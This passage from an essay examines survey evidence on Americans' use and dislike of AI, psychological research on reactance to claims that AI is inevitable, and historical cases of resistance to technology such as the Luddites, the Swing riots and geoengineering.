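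There are other reasons why a year-old policy might annoy people less. People who have lived with a policy may have found it better than they feared, which is learning rather than rationalization. That could explain the Scottish figures and why Stockholm's congestion charge became popular after it began. It cannot explain the experimental results, because nobody had lived under the imaginary policies. Participants in the experiments may have assumed that a policy that had survived for a year must be working tolerably well. They may also have simply preferred existing arrangements, a tendency known as status quo bias. Xiao, Lam and colleagues repeated four classic tests of that bias with American participants and found strong support for it in three.

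### How well the findings hold up

There seems to be no published direct replication of either the 2002 or the 2012 experiments. Laurin's field studies and the work by Granulo and colleagues support the broader idea that people object less to a change once it is settled, but neither repeats the most relevant comparison here, between a restriction that is certain and one that is almost certain. The evidence for that comparison comes from 76 students and 258 adults, and the adults were split into eight groups of about 32.

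Kay and colleagues based their prediction partly on dissonance theory, and a failed replication has also raised doubts about that theory. *When replication fails* (Sleegers et al., 2024) discusses this replication, the largest attempt by multiple laboratories to repeat a classic experiment in which people who argue for a view they reject are supposed to move towards it. The experiment concerned people's own behaviour, so the failure does not directly contradict the finding that people rationalize elections and laws.

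Kay and colleagues also mention an earlier study that looked for rationalization of events such as higher ticket prices at sports matches and found none. They think the students did not care enough about those events. Researchers could explain away almost any failure to find an effect this way, but Kay and colleagues later tested the explanation by comparing large tuition changes with small ones.

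The evidence that pushy language provokes reactance is broader. Researchers usually compare a message full of words like "must" and "should" with one that uses "perhaps" and "maybe". Rosenberg and colleagues report that the forceful version has backfired repeatedly, in areas from health to consumer behaviour. Adding "but you are free to refuse" to a request can make people more likely to agree.

### What to expect from calling AI inevitable

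Suppose a hospital tells its nurses that within three years AI will write the notes on every ward, whatever anyone thinks. The nurses value writing their own notes, so the announcement threatens a freedom. If they believe it completely, they will probably either begin to see advantages in the software or give up. Then they hear that another hospital has withdrawn the same software. The announcement still threatens their freedom, but now they have a reason to doubt it, like the Americans who read that a phone ban would very likely pass. They will probably like the software less than if the hospital had made no prediction.

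Laurin and colleagues applied the same reasoning to the uprisings then under way in the Middle East. They suggested that citizens rationalize what a regime does while it seems permanent, but may turn against it when they learn that similar regimes have fallen. AI's opponents would not have to win often to have this effect, since a quite small chance of failure was enough in the phone experiment. Any visible victory could do it, such as a contract that limits how an employer may use AI. As long as opponents keep winning some fights, calling AI inevitable should produce reactance and strengthen the opposition. The usual phrase, "adapt or be left behind", would add to the reactance because it implies that people are not free to refuse.

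The prediction applies to claims about deployment. A nurse loses nothing by hearing that somebody will always have a copy of an AI model. The prediction also applies mainly to people with something at stake, since occasional drivers and voters without a party hardly responded in the experiments. A national poll could therefore miss a strong reaction among nurses or translators. Some people will not react because they never knew they had a choice. Someone who has never wondered whether a person or a program reads their loan application will not feel a loss when the bank switches to a program.

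Reactance can also work in AI's favour. If a school announces that it will probably ban a chatbot, pupils who already use it might become keener on it because they would be losing a freedom. Politicians who propose to restrict AI can expect some of the hostility that its promoters face.

The prediction is less certain for AI than for the policies in these studies. A smoking ban starts on a particular day, and people can then get used to it, whereas a bank might install one AI system in June, a school another in September, and both might replace them the following year. People may come to terms with the software at their own workplace, because it has a starting date, but there is no day on which AI as a whole is settled. If Granulo and colleagues are right that people dwell on their losses during a transition, one that never ends could keep them dwelling on those losses. Acceptance fell after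 chatbots became popular, which gives no sign that people were quickly rationalizing AI.

Theory does not settle how people react to repeated unwelcome changes. Rosenberg and colleagues describe a proposed "reactive spiral", in which someone still angry about one threat becomes more sensitive to the next. But they also describe experiments in which people vented their reactance on a first message and then resisted a second one less, and others in which repeated failure led to helplessness. Much of AI's spread may not provoke anyone, because it comes in software updates that few people notice, whereas a speech about how nobody can escape AI draws attention to their lack of choice. Laurin, Kay and colleagues (2013), in *Response to restrictive policies*, found that participants responded favourably to restrictive policies when nothing drew their attention to the restriction.

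The studies also mostly concern governments, which can claim to act for the public. The speed limit and the phone ban came with a safety argument that most readers could accept. When a company introduces AI to cut costs, the people who lose by it may see no gain for society that offsets their losses. Granulo and colleagues' results suggest that this would make them more resistant.

Researchers do not seem to have published an experiment comparing the opinions of people who were told that AI is inevitable with those of people who were not. The closest experiments vary something else. *Proactive AI Adoption can be Threatening* (2025) asked participants to imagine preparing a presentation with help, either requested or uninvited, from a colleague or ChatGPT. The experiments measured whether uninvited help threatened people's sense of themselves, not whether they could refuse AI in the long run.

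*Exploring college students' resistance to mandatory use of sports apps* examines a case closer to an employer's order to use AI, in which a university requires students to go running with an app. It cites several studies in which reactance to compulsory technology was associated with negative attitudes and less willingness to comply. Hostility to AI can have other causes, however. *The Hidden Costs of AI-Mediated Political Outreach* (2026), a study of campaigning in the United States and Britain, predicts that voters will feel reactance when a campaign openly tries to persuade them, but that they will dislike an AI campaigner because they think a machine should not be doing the job.

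Researchers could test this directly by telling some parents that software will certainly mark essays at their children's school, telling others that it very probably will, and making no prediction to the rest. Half of the parents in each group would also read about a nearby school that dropped the software after parents objected. If the hypothesis is right, parents who read only that the software is certain should rate it higher than those who heard no prediction, and this difference should reverse among parents who also read about the other school. The researchers could also ask parents to sign a petition against the software. Parents who had rationalized it and parents who were resigned to it might both decline, but the resigned parents would still give it a low rating.

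## How AI can be widely used and widely disliked

Pew Research Center's *Americans and AI 2026* (2026) reports that 49% of American adults used AI chatbots in February 2026, up from a third in 2024, and that 24% used one every day. But in the same survey of 5,119 people, 40% expected AI's impact on society over the next 20 years to be negative, and only 16% expected it to be positive.

### How many Americans use AI, and how many dislike it

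Estimates of use depend on what counts as using AI. In Rutgers' *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don’t Want It in Charge*, 72% of 5,154 adults surveyed in July 2026 had used at least one major AI tool, up from 50% in late 2024. That total includes people who tried ChatGPT once and never used it again. Rutgers surveyed people online without a random sample, so its respondents may use AI more than most Americans do. The two surveys produced similar estimates of daily use, with Rutgers' at 27%.

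Estimates of dislike depend on the answers people can choose from. In the ABC News poll of October 2026, almost everyone took a side, and they split 57% to 42% against AI. Pew let people answer that the good and bad effects would be equal, and 31% did, while another 13% were unsure. In Gallup's *Americans Cool Toward AI* (2026), 52% said AI does equal amounts of harm and good, 39% said it does more harm, and 9% said it does more good.

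The ABC News poll found 17 or 18 points more negative opinion than the Pew and Gallup surveys, and 26 to 33 points more positive opinion. The surveys differ in date and wording, so the comparison is rough, but people in the middle seem to lean slightly towards AI when they have to choose. Saying that most Americans are firmly against AI would therefore overstate the opposition. Firm supporters are still much rarer than firm opponents. In the ABC News poll, 2% called AI "extremely" good for society and 17% called it extremely bad.

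Labow (2026), in *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*, reports that 64% of 2,140 American adults polled in late September 2026 thought AI was moving too fast, and 8% thought it was moving too slowly. The poll, by the Associated Press and the research organisation NORC, used a random sample and had a margin of error of 2.9 points. In February, Pew had found that 63% thought AI was moving too fast.

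CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) found in September that Americans wanted to slow AI development but not stop it.

People object most when AI makes decisions about them. They can ignore a recipe from ChatGPT, but not software that rejects their loan application. Fewer than one in ten of the Rutgers respondents would let AI make the final decision on hiring, loans, college admission, parole or priority for a medical procedure, and between 45% and 54% did not want it used in those decisions at all. In *Americans Are Open to AI in Healthcare*, Yam, Kikuchi and Pasquini (2026) found that 60% of 3,488 adults were uncomfortable with AI in tasks such as diagnosis and treatment, twice the share who were comfortable. Better performance might not change their minds. When Quinnipiac University (2026) asked people to suppose that an AI tool read medical scans more accurately than a human, 81%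 still wanted both the tool and a human, and 3% would have relied on the tool alone.

### Opinion since 2021

If people disliked AI mainly because it was unfamiliar, their concern should have fallen as they began to use it. The table combines Pew's figures for ChatGPT use with responses to its long-running question about AI in daily life. *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (Park, 2026) extends those responses to June 2026.

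| Year | Have used ChatGPT | More concerned than excited about AI | More excited than concerned |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | Not yet released | 37% | 18% |
| 2022 | Not asked | 38% | 15% |
| 2023 | 18% | 52% | 10% |
| 2024 | 23% | 51% | 11% |
| 2025 | 34% | 50% | 10% |
| 2026 | 44% | 52% | 9% |

Concern about AI jumped in the year after ChatGPT appeared, then held steady while the share of people using ChatGPT more than doubled. Pew changed its question about ChatGPT slightly in 2026, but that could hardly explain such a large increase in use.

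Gallup's results are less steady. The share of respondents who said AI does more harm than good fell from 40% in 2023 to 31% in 2025, then rose to 39% in 2026. In the Rutgers surveys, the share of Americans who were angry about AI rose from 19% in late 2024 to 30% in the summer of 2026.

Young adults changed their minds most. In 2024, 27% of Gallup's respondents under 30 thought AI did more harm than good, and by 2026, 47% did. Younger people also use AI more. According to Pew, 57% of adults under 50 use ChatGPT, compared with 28% of older adults. Many young adults are looking for their first job, and the share of young adults who expect AI to reduce the number of jobs rose from 62% to 75% in a year.

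Regular use of AI does not seem to teach people much about it. Rutgers asked respondents to judge whether 12 statements about AI were accurate. The average score was 48%, and people who used AI every day scored 49%. Among daily users, 48% were worried about AI, compared with half of all Americans.

Some of the movement in opinion has more to do with politics than with AI. In late 2024, 56% of Democrats and 45% of Republicans were confident that AI would act in the public interest. By August 2026, after Donald Trump had returned to the presidency, the figures were 44% of Democrats and 56% of Republicans. Overall confidence stayed at 46%. Pew found a similar reversal in confidence that the government could regulate AI. Supporters of both parties could have learned much the same things about the technology, so they were probably reacting to who was in charge of it.

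New complaints about AI have also appeared. Ramakrishnan and Sanders (2026), in *Americans are increasingly concerned about the environmental impact of AI*, report that 53% of Americans were highly concerned about AI's environmental impact, up from 41% a year earlier. Someone who has become comfortable with chatbots may still object to the power stations that supply them.

*Reduced AI Acceptance After the Generative AI Boom* found that acceptance of AI fell in Switzerland, based on surveys of 1,514 people in early 2022 and 1,488 in the summer of 2023. The surveys asked how acceptable it would be for an AI system to make seven kinds of decision: detecting fake news, setting insurance premiums, granting loans, diagnosing patients, choosing job candidates for interview, ending a medical therapy and releasing prisoners. Acceptance fell significantly for five of the seven according to the paper's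 text, but for only four according to its main figure. Respondents said that only a human should make the decision in 18% of answers in the first survey and 26% in the second.

By the second survey, 45% of respondents had tried ChatGPT or used it regularly. The two surveys questioned different people, so they cannot show whether those who had tried it were the ones who changed their minds. News coverage of AI was also growing quickly, and it may have contributed as much to the change as people's own use of AI.

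Women's acceptance fell significantly in five of the seven cases, while men's did so only for loans. In the United States, NORC's *AI Adoption Report* (2026) found that women's personal use of AI rose from 43% to 58% between April and November 2025, a larger increase than men's. The two findings come from different countries and years, but they suggest that a group's approval of AI shouldn't be inferred from how quickly it takes up the technology.

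### Why countries differ

Americans are unusually negative about AI. In an Ipsos survey included in Stanford University's AI Index for 2025, 83% of respondents in China and 80% in Indonesia thought products and services using AI had more benefits than drawbacks. Only 39% in the United States and 36% in the Netherlands agreed.

The Chinese figure probably overstates national approval, because Ipsos surveys people online and its Chinese respondents are more urban, educated and affluent than the general population. Some may also hesitate to criticise a technology that their government promotes. These problems are unlikely to explain the whole 44-point gap, since Indonesians are almost as positive.

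Personal values do not seem to explain the gap between countries either, since the most and least favourable of Flanders and Nungsari's groups were only 13 points apart, though on a different question. More likely, people judge AI by what they expect from the companies and governments in charge of it. People who have seen wages rise as new technology arrived have reason to expect the same again, but many Americans expect the gains to go to somebody else. In March 2026, 47% told Quinnipiac University that the people and organisations leading AI's development did not represent their interests, up from 37% a year earlier, and only 5% thought they did. Pew found that 67% had little or no confidence in the government to regulate AI effectively. This explanation fits the American polls, but nobody has shown that it accounts for the gap between countries.

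In the Ipsos surveys, the share of people who saw more benefits than drawbacks in AI products rose by 10 points in both Germany and France between 2022 and 2024, and by 4 in the United States. Approval was therefore growing in two of Switzerland's neighbours at roughly the time when the Swiss were becoming less accepting of AI decisions. Both trends can be real, since a person may enjoy a translation app and not want software to decide who gets parole. Approval of AI products may well keep growing with use in some countries, but it need not extend to other uses of AI by organisations.

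### How use grows without approval

The easiest way to gain users is to switch a feature on for everybody. Search engines now put AI summaries above their results, and 60% of American adults told Pew that they read them, while another 10% were not sure whether they had. Since only 49% use chatbots, at least 11% must read the summaries without using a chatbot. A person who dislikes AI has to scroll past the summary every time or find out how to avoid it. Most people leave default settings alone, so a company can gain millions of users overnight without persuading them to use the feature.

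Employers can require workers to use AI. In the Rutgers survey, 44% of employed adults used AI for work, and 31% said their job required it. If everyone who is required to use AI does so, about seven in ten people who use it for work have to. Some of them would surely use it anyway, but their use isn't evidence of that.

Many others use AI because they fear falling behind, like the German pupils who relied on ChatGPT for schoolwork. A job applicant who writes each letter without AI competes with people who use it to send out hundreds, and employers may then need software to sort them all. According to the Swiss study, organisations have the same fear, which leads them to add AI to their products without fully considering whether the public wants it.

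The pressure to use AI resembles a network effect, in which a product becomes more valuable to each user as more people use it. A telephone, for example, is useless to someone whose friends have none. Chatbots have a weaker network effect, because a chatbot can answer a question just as well when nobody else uses one. But other people's use can still make refusing harder. Granovetter's threshold model describes how such pressure can spread a technology through a whole group, including members who would never have been the first to adopt it.

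Finally, people may use AI because it helps them, even though they fear what will happen if everyone uses it. In Pew's survey, 30% of adults, or about six in ten chatbot users, said chatbots helped their productivity, and only 5% of adults said chatbots hurt it. In the ABC News poll, 65% saw a high risk that AI would eliminate many jobs, which could be true even if chatbots help the people who use them.

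Suppose 100 freelance translators compete for the same work. Each can earn an extra $100 a week by using AI to translate faster. But every translator who does so pushes down the going rate a little, which costs each of the 100 translators $2 a week. A translator who adopts AI gains $100 and loses $2, so adopting it leaves her $98 a week better off. If all 100 adopt it, each gains $100 and loses $200, and so ends up $100 a week worse off than before.

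A translator who stops using AI loses the $100 and recovers only $2, so none of them gains by giving it up. In general, if using a technology brings its user a benefit *b* and costs each of *N* people an amount *c*, everyone will use it when *b* is greater than *c*, but everyone will end up worse off when *N* × *c* is greater than *b*. All 100 translators could therefore use AI every day and still vote to ban it. Their customers would vote against a ban because they pay less for translations, so the example does not show that a ban would benefit society.

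### Social media as a precedent

Social media has been widely used and widely disliked for years. In a Pew survey of July 2020, 64% of Americans said it had a mostly negative effect on the way things were going in the country, and 10% said mostly positive. About seven in ten used Facebook then, and about as many did in 2025. Evidently, disapproval on this scale does not have to drive users away, and people did not have to change their minds to keep using Facebook for another five years.

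An experiment published in 2023 by the economists Leonardo Bursztyn, Benjamin Handel, Rafael Jiménez-Durán and Christopher Roth helps to explain why. They asked American college students how much they would need to be paid to deactivate their TikTok or Instagram accounts for four weeks while other students kept theirs. Users wanted an average of $59 to leave TikTok and $47 to leave Instagram. Taken alone, these figures suggest that both products made their users considerably better off.

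But the researchers also asked how much the students would accept or pay to have their fellow students' accounts deactivated along with their own. On average, users were willing to pay $28 to get everyone off TikTok and $10 to get everyone off Instagram. Real money was at stake, so the students were not just repeating a fashionable complaint. Much of the value they placed on having an account came from not wanting to be the only person without one.

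People may not keep using AI for the same reason. A student who quits Instagram while friends stay on it misses invitations and gossip, but quitting ChatGPT while friends still use it mostly means losing its help. If a chatbot is useful regardless of what others do, fewer users will probably want it to disappear. The comparison with Instagram fits best where people use AI to keep up with each other, as in schoolwork and job applications.

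Social media also shows that disapproval can matter after a long delay. In December 2025, more than twenty years after Facebook was founded, Australia began to require the major platforms to keep children under 16 from having accounts. By then the platforms were long familiar, and many of the parents who supported the law used them every day.

### Does using AI show that people want it?

Economists often prefer to judge what people want by what they do, an approach known as revealed preference. Complaining to a pollster takes little effort, but using a chatbot takes time and sometimes money. On this view, someone who says AI is bad for society and then opens ChatGPT has shown what they really think, and firms can ignore the polls.

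The objection is partly right. Many people use chatbots because they like what chatbots do for them. In the Pew survey, 25% of adults used them for fun or entertainment, which is rarely required for work. People can also still abstain, since 51% of adults did not use chatbots at all. The Next Web (2026) reports that 60% of those non-users cited a lack of interest. They make up about three in ten American adults, which suggests that many of the people who do use chatbots choose to.

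But a choice only reveals a preference between the options a person has. A translator can choose between using AI and being slower than the translators who do. They cannot choose a market in which no translator uses it, so their behaviour does not show whether they would prefer one. The TikTok users were consistent in demanding money to quit on their own and offering money for everyone to quit. People who drive to work in heavy traffic may likewise vote for a tax on driving.

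When people choose a product themselves, their use of it is good evidence that it benefits them, given what everyone else is doing. Use is much weaker evidence of benefit when an employer chose the product or it was turned on by default.

### What the polls cannot show

Polls show what people say about AI when asked, but not how often they otherwise think about it or what they would do about it. In a YouGov survey (2026), 19% of Americans expected AI to affect their lives a great deal, while 38% expected it to affect them only a little or not at all. People in the second group may sincerely think AI is bad for society and still never write to a politician about it.

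Most poll questions also omit what people might have to give up to get what they want. Slowing AI down sounds attractive when nobody mentions that it might delay a cure for a disease or give China a lead. *Voters say go slow on AI development* (Balara, 2025) describes a Fox News poll that did mention China. Eight in ten voters still preferred a careful approach that managed risks over rapid progress that kept America ahead. But "careful" is an appealing word, and the question did not ask voters to give up anything of their own. Pollsters also don't usually ask whether a person would pay more for a product without AI or turn down a job that required it.

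Even people who care a great deal may have no way to act on their discontent. In the AP-NORC poll, 23% trusted the Democratic Party more to handle AI and 21% trusted the Republican Party more, but 39% trusted neither to do a good job. A voter who wants stricter rules cannot easily vote for them if both parties seem equally bad. Others have concluded that nothing they do will make a difference. Fortune's *64% of Americans think AI is moving too fast* (2026) reports that Ron Theusch, a truck driver in Minnesota, told the Associated Press he feared losing his job to self-driving trucks. "I really don't have anything I can do to control it," he said.

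Theusch sounds resigned, but in a poll limited to whether AI is moving too fast, he would fall into the same category as someone organising a protest. A resigned person can still want a different outcome. The Future of Life Institute (2025), which campaigns for limits on advanced AI, found that Americans tended to see the development of such AI as inevitable, yet nearly three-quarters wanted it to be slow and heavily regulated. Just under two-thirds supported an immediate pause until developers could prove the technology safe.

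Anger may predict people's behaviour better than worry does, because political psychologists have generally found that angry people are more likely to take part in politics. The rise in anger that Rutgers found could therefore matter more than the steady level of concern that Pew found. Votes, boycotts and strikes would be better evidence still, since they require effort or sacrifice, though people may vote against a data centre because of electricity bills as much as AI.

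## Whether resistance to new technology usually fails

Transformer's *History suggests the AI backlash will fail* argues that people who strike, petition or riot against a technology nearly always fail to stop it, and predicts that the economic backlash against AI will be "noisy, full of drama and ultimately fruitless". Its examples go back to Socrates, who feared that writing would make people forgetful. In the 18th century, the French statesman Malesherbes worried that people were getting their news from papers instead of the pulpit, and in the 1930s, critics of radio thought it would keep children indoors and leave them weak. All three technologies spread regardless. The article also finds very few cases in which a union, guild or other group of workers completely blocked a technology in the long run.

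The Harvard professor Calestous Juma (2016), in *Innovation and Its Enemies*, argues that public worries about health, morals or the environment are often legitimate but may conceal economic ones. In *When people become innovation's greatest threats*, an interview about the book in The Conversation, he says that people resist a technology to avoid losing something, such as income, identity or power, rather than just because it is new or because they are ignorant. He says they resist more strongly when a few people seem likely to get the benefits while many share the risks, or when the harm is immediate and the benefits come later.

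Juma's history covers 600 years, and several of the technologies people resisted, including margarine and recorded music, are now ordinary. American opponents of margarine won special laws on its taxation, labelling and sale, but people still eat it. In Africa, an early fear that mobile phones caused cancer faded as the phones proved useful. Yet Juma calls the phrase "resistance is futile" a cliché. He worries about resistance because it can succeed and deny people technologies that would help them.

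### Why the Luddites lost

The Luddites were English textile workers who smashed machinery in the 1810s. They took their name from Ned Ludd, an apprentice who, according to legend, broke two knitting frames in 1779. They usually attacked at night, in bands of fewer than a dozen. In one raid in early 1812, masked men with pistols and hammers entered George Ball's house near Nottingham, hit him and destroyed five stocking frames.

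The Luddite leaders had a lot to lose. In Yorkshire they were croppers, who trimmed the surface of woollen cloth by hand. Croppers served a seven-year apprenticeship, and a machine could make that training worthless. Most textile workers were unskilled and already used to hardship. The industry employed as many as a million people, but only a few thousand became active Luddites.

The government sent about 12,000 soldiers to the Midlands and the north. That was a bigger army than Wellington had taken to Spain and Portugal in 1808, as Eric Hobsbawm points out in *The machine breakers* (1952). Large majorities in both houses of Parliament voted to make machine-breaking punishable by death. Lord Byron opposed the crackdown in his first speech in the House of Lords, but few others joined him.

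Transformer explains the defeat by pointing out that few people were skilled textile workers but nearly everyone bought cloth, so far more people stood to gain from the machines than to lose. This explanation is incomplete, because people with a lot at stake usually fight harder than people with a little. Suppose a machine saves each of a million buyers one shilling a year and costs each of 5,000 croppers £8 a year. The buyers gain £50,000 between them and the croppers lose £40,000, but each cropper has 160 times as much at stake as each buyer, and few buyers would campaign to save a shilling.

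Buyers, however, could affect the outcome without organizing. Each time one of them chose the cheaper cloth, a little more work moved from the croppers to the machines. The croppers could stop this only by breaking the machines or persuading Parliament to restrict them, but soldiers were protecting the machines and Parliament refused to act.

Hobsbawm puts more weight on the soldiers. He thinks the public mostly sympathised with the machine-breakers and opposed the innovating manufacturers, who won with the help of the state. Nobody in Nottinghamshire denounced a single Luddite, though plenty of small employers must have known who they were. In Rossendale, in Lancashire, merchants and woollen manufacturers passed resolutions against power looms some years before workers smashed the looms, because small firms feared the machines would strengthen their largest competitors.

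The two accounts are compatible, because a person could pity the croppers and still buy the cheaper cloth. In that case the machines spread through use without much acceptance, as chatbots have in the United States. But the accounts suggest different lessons for opponents of a technology. Winning over the public would not have saved the Luddites if they lost because customers wanted cheap cloth, but if the army defeated them, a government with different sympathies might have changed the outcome, or at least the terms on which the machines were adopted.

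Timing also worked against workers who resisted machines. Hobsbawm observes that employers tended to introduce machines in prosperous years, when jobs were easy to find and few people objected. By the time hardship returned, other workers were running the machines, and the displaced workers, no longer employed in the factory, had no power to bargain.

Many machine-breakers had aims other than stopping technology. The Luddites of the East Midlands destroyed old frames as well as new ones to force concessions from employers on wages and other matters. Hobsbawm calls this "collective bargaining by riot", and it had often worked in the previous century. Miners in Northumberland burned pit-head machinery in the 1740s and won a sizeable pay rise. Rioters in Lancashire in 1778–80 objected to factories, so they destroyed the larger spinning machines that only a factory could use and spared those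 with up to 24 spindles, which could be used at home.

Even workers who did want to keep machines out sometimes succeeded for a while. In 1802 the shearmen of Wiltshire, who did the same work as the Yorkshire croppers, burned hayricks and attacked mills. In 1816 petitioners recalled that Trowbridge had had no finishing machines during the war with France, but complained that their number was now "Increasing Every Day".

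The scribes of Venice had faced a similar problem more than three centuries earlier. Filippo de Strata, a member of a religious community on the island of Murano, asked the city's ruler in 1473 or 1474 to ban printing. He complained that printers were putting scribes out of work, corrupting readers with Ovid's love poetry and publishing books full of mistakes. The ruler did not ban printing, and by 1500 almost 150 presses had published more than 4,000 editions in the city.

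Engelsberg Ideas' *The war against printing* adds that customers went on commissioning manuscripts from scribes for decades. One scribe, Zacharias Callierges, became a printer, then went back to work as a scribe when his press failed. De Strata was also right about the mistakes in printed books. The first printed edition of Ovid's works was very inaccurate, but readers prized it for being first and neglected a much better edition that appeared a few months later.

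### Losing out while the country grows richer

Economists distinguish two effects of labour-saving machines. The displacement effect is the loss of work when machines replace people. The compensation effect is the new jobs and higher wages and living standards that eventually follow as the economy becomes more productive. In Britain, compensation was slow to follow displacement. For about three decades before the 1840s, productivity and profits rose but wages and living standards did not. Historians call this period Engels' Pause, after Friedrich Engels, who noticed the trend while living in Manchester.

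A cropper who was 30 in 1812 would have been 58 in 1840. If he lost his trade to a machine, he could have spent the rest of his working life waiting for the gains from industrialisation to make up for it. His grandchildren probably lived better than he did because of those gains. But he had broken machines because he expected them to ruin him, and the later success of the textile industry does not refute that prediction.

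People who call the Luddites mistaken often confuse a claim about the whole economy over a century with a claim about one trade over a working life. The economist David Ricardo, who was not opposed to industry, thought workers' hostility to machinery was well founded. Juma says that perceptions of loss drive resistance, "not actual evidence", but perceived losses can also be real. The best evidence of this comes from English farms.

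### Whether the Swing riots delayed the threshing machine

English labourers threshed grain by hand in winter, using a wooden flail to loosen it from its husk. This work could provide up to half of their income for the season. A horse-powered threshing machine made each worker about five times as productive, so farmers needed far fewer labourers. In August 1830 labourers in Kent began to riot, and unrest spread across the country. Rioters burned property, demanded higher wages, and sent threatening letters in the name of an imaginary Captain Swing. They attacked 514 threshing machines in the second half of 1830.

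Caprettini and Voth (2020), in *Rage against the Machines*, used newspaper advertisements and farming surveys to find out which of 9,674 parishes had threshing machines. The chance of a riot was 26.1% in parishes with a machine and 13.6% in those without. The labourers were right that the machines were taking their winter work, since winter unemployment was 7.6% where the machines had spread and 5.5% elsewhere, while summer unemployment was no different.

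That comparison might still mislead, because farmers may have avoided buying machines where they expected trouble. Caprettini and Voth therefore used soil as a natural experiment. The early machines were profitable only for wheat, and farmers grew less wheat on heavy clay, so clay parishes had fewer machines for reasons unrelated to how likely their labourers were to riot. These parishes also had fewer riots in 1830–32, though they had been no calmer than others before, which supports the conclusion that the machines caused unrest. The link between machines and riots was about three times as strong in parishes far from manufacturing towns as in those nearer, probably because labourers near a town could leave for other work.

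It is harder to establish whether the unrest then slowed the machines' spread. The state crushed the riots, and Randall (2009), in *Captain Swing*, reports that 19 people were executed and 481 transported to Australia. He also quotes the 1969 conclusion of Hobsbawm and his fellow historian George Rudé that threshing machines "did not return on the old scale" and that these labourers were the most effective machine-breakers of the century.

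Collins, in *The Diffusion of the Threshing Machine in Britain, 1790-1880*, agrees that the riots changed farmers' behaviour. Many farmers put their machines aside to placate the labourers, and some did so on their landlords' orders. The machines spread faster after 1835, when farms needed more labour, and especially after 1850, when workers were leaving the countryside. Even then, many farmers at first threshed only their wheat by machine and kept the flail for barley, to avoid displacing too many people at once. Collins finds that employers in the 1860s were still applying the lessons of 1830. By the 1880s, machines threshed nearly all the corn in Britain.

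An earlier discussion paper, also called *Rage Against the Machines*, makes a stronger claim about the delay. According to its abstract, patenting and the adoption of new technology slowed for decades in the areas where people had rioted. The published article's abstract omits this result, which therefore warrants more caution than the finding that machines caused riots.

The riots may not fully explain the delay. Places with many underemployed labourers were likely to riot, but labour there was also cheap, so farmers had less reason to buy a machine. Farmers and magistrates also had doubts about the machines. A parish had to support labourers who were out of work, which offset some of the machines' savings. In one part of Wiltshire, farmers left their machines out for the mob to destroy. Hobsbawm concedes that nobody can separate the labourers' influence from their employers' reluctance.

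The riots probably delayed the threshing machine in southern England by at least several years. Even a temporary delay could help the labourers. A man of 45 who kept his winter work for another ten or fifteen years avoided most of the loss he feared, and when the machines came back, younger labourers had more chance of finding other work. But the people whom the courts punished suffered terribly, and the wage rises that the rioters won soon disappeared.

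Whether resistance seems to have failed therefore depends on when someone judges it. In 1832 the threshing machine would have looked defeated by protest in much of the south, but by 1880 it looked unstoppable. A historian who counts only permanent and complete bans as successes will find very few, because a ban can always fail later.

### The technologies that nobody remembers

People judge how often resistance to new technology fails from the cases they know, which may not be a fair sample. If some kinds of case are easier to remember than others, generalizing from remembered cases is an error called selection bias.

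Suppose people have resisted 20 technologies. Ten spread anyway, and opponents stopped the other ten. Everyone remembers the ten that spread, because they are in daily use, but only two of the others. Resistance failed in 83% of the cases people remember (ten of 12), but in only 50% of all cases.

More generally, let *f* be the true share of cases in which resistance fails, *a* the share of those failures that people remember, and *b* the share of successes that they remember. The apparent failure rate is then *fa* / (*fa* + (1 − *f*)*b*). In the example, *f* is 0.5, *a* is 1 and *b* is 0.2, which gives 0.5 / 0.6, or 83%. If people remembered failures and successes equally well, *a* and *b* would cancel out and the apparent rate would equal *f*.

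The bias could be smaller than this, because people also forget that technologies that spread were once opposed. Few margarine eaters know about the laws against it. If people remember the opposition to only four of the ten technologies that spread, resistance seems to fail in four cases out of six, or 67%. Campaigners may have the opposite bias, since they tell each other about their victories over nuclear power or genetically modified food. The true rate is unknown because nobody has a complete list of contested technologies.

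Matthijs Maas argues in Verfassungsblog's *Paths Untaken* (2022) that people have forgotten many cases of abandoned technologies. Governments started or considered between 31 and 38 nuclear weapons programmes and abandoned most of them. That complicates the argument of Barnett and colleagues, who treat nuclear weapons as a technology that countries could not give up because it had no substitute. The physicist Edward Teller planned a bomb 670,000 times as powerful as the one dropped on Hiroshima, but it was never built. The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union all gave up "death dust", a radiological weapon.

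Maas gives two reasons why such cases are forgotten. People remember a dangerous new weapon or a broken arms treaty more readily than a machine that was never built. People who do hear of an abandoned project also tend to assume that it would never have worked, and that governments would have raced to build it if it could. He suspects that his own list is too short, since many decisions not to build something left no public record.

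Even violent public protest can partly disappear from the record. Hobsbawm and Rudé searched thoroughly and counted 1,475 incidents in the Swing riots, but local historians later found 3,283.

But many of Maas's cases involve no resistance. Weavers went without the flying shuttle for about five thousand years, until 1733, apparently because nobody had thought of it. For centuries, English investors avoided mechanised sawmills because they wrongly believed that Parliament had banned them. Here a false belief kept a useful machine out of use, the reverse of what happened with the ten firms that all adopted an AI system after a false report. Such cases show that a useful technology can go unused for a long time, but they should not count as victories for protesters.

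### Valuable technologies that people held back

The research group AI Impacts has looked for cases that test the inevitability argument more directly. Its *Incentivized technologies not pursued* lists "resisted technological temptations", cases where someone had a large incentive to pursue a technology but held back because it might harm others. The group has investigated three of these: nuclear power, geoengineering and vaccine challenge trials.

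Geoengineering means deliberately altering the planet's environment to counteract climate change. The most discussed method is spraying particles into the upper atmosphere to reflect sunlight. AI Impacts' *Resisted Technological Temptation* (2023) estimates that this would cost $1–10 billion a year directly and bring the world benefits of $1–10 trillion a year by mid-century. A large country acting alone might have a net gain of around $10 billion a year. Yet no country had tried it by March 2023, when AI Impacts published the estimate.

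Opponents of geoengineering had acted early, while it was still being researched. Until 2006, scientists observed a taboo against publishing on it, and only one or two papers appeared each year. Then the atmospheric chemist Paul Crutzen broke the taboo, and by 2009 researchers were publishing more than 50 a year. Outdoor experiments were harder to carry out, because most climate scientists opposed geoengineering, which made funding scarce, and environmental groups fought individual experiments, sometimes together with indigenous groups. Researchers had planned two outdoor experiments since 2010 and carried out neither. Without such experiments, governments could not learn how large the risks were, and they were unwilling to go ahead without knowing.

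The same ignorance weakens the example. AI Impacts thinks the risks of geoengineering are much smaller than those of unchecked climate change, but the risks it lists include shifts in rainfall, damage to the ozone layer and "unknown unknowns". If one of these turned out to be severe, opponents would have prevented a disaster, and the trillions would never have existed. Still, the case shows that a few scientists and campaigners can hold back a technology that looks cheap and hugely profitable.

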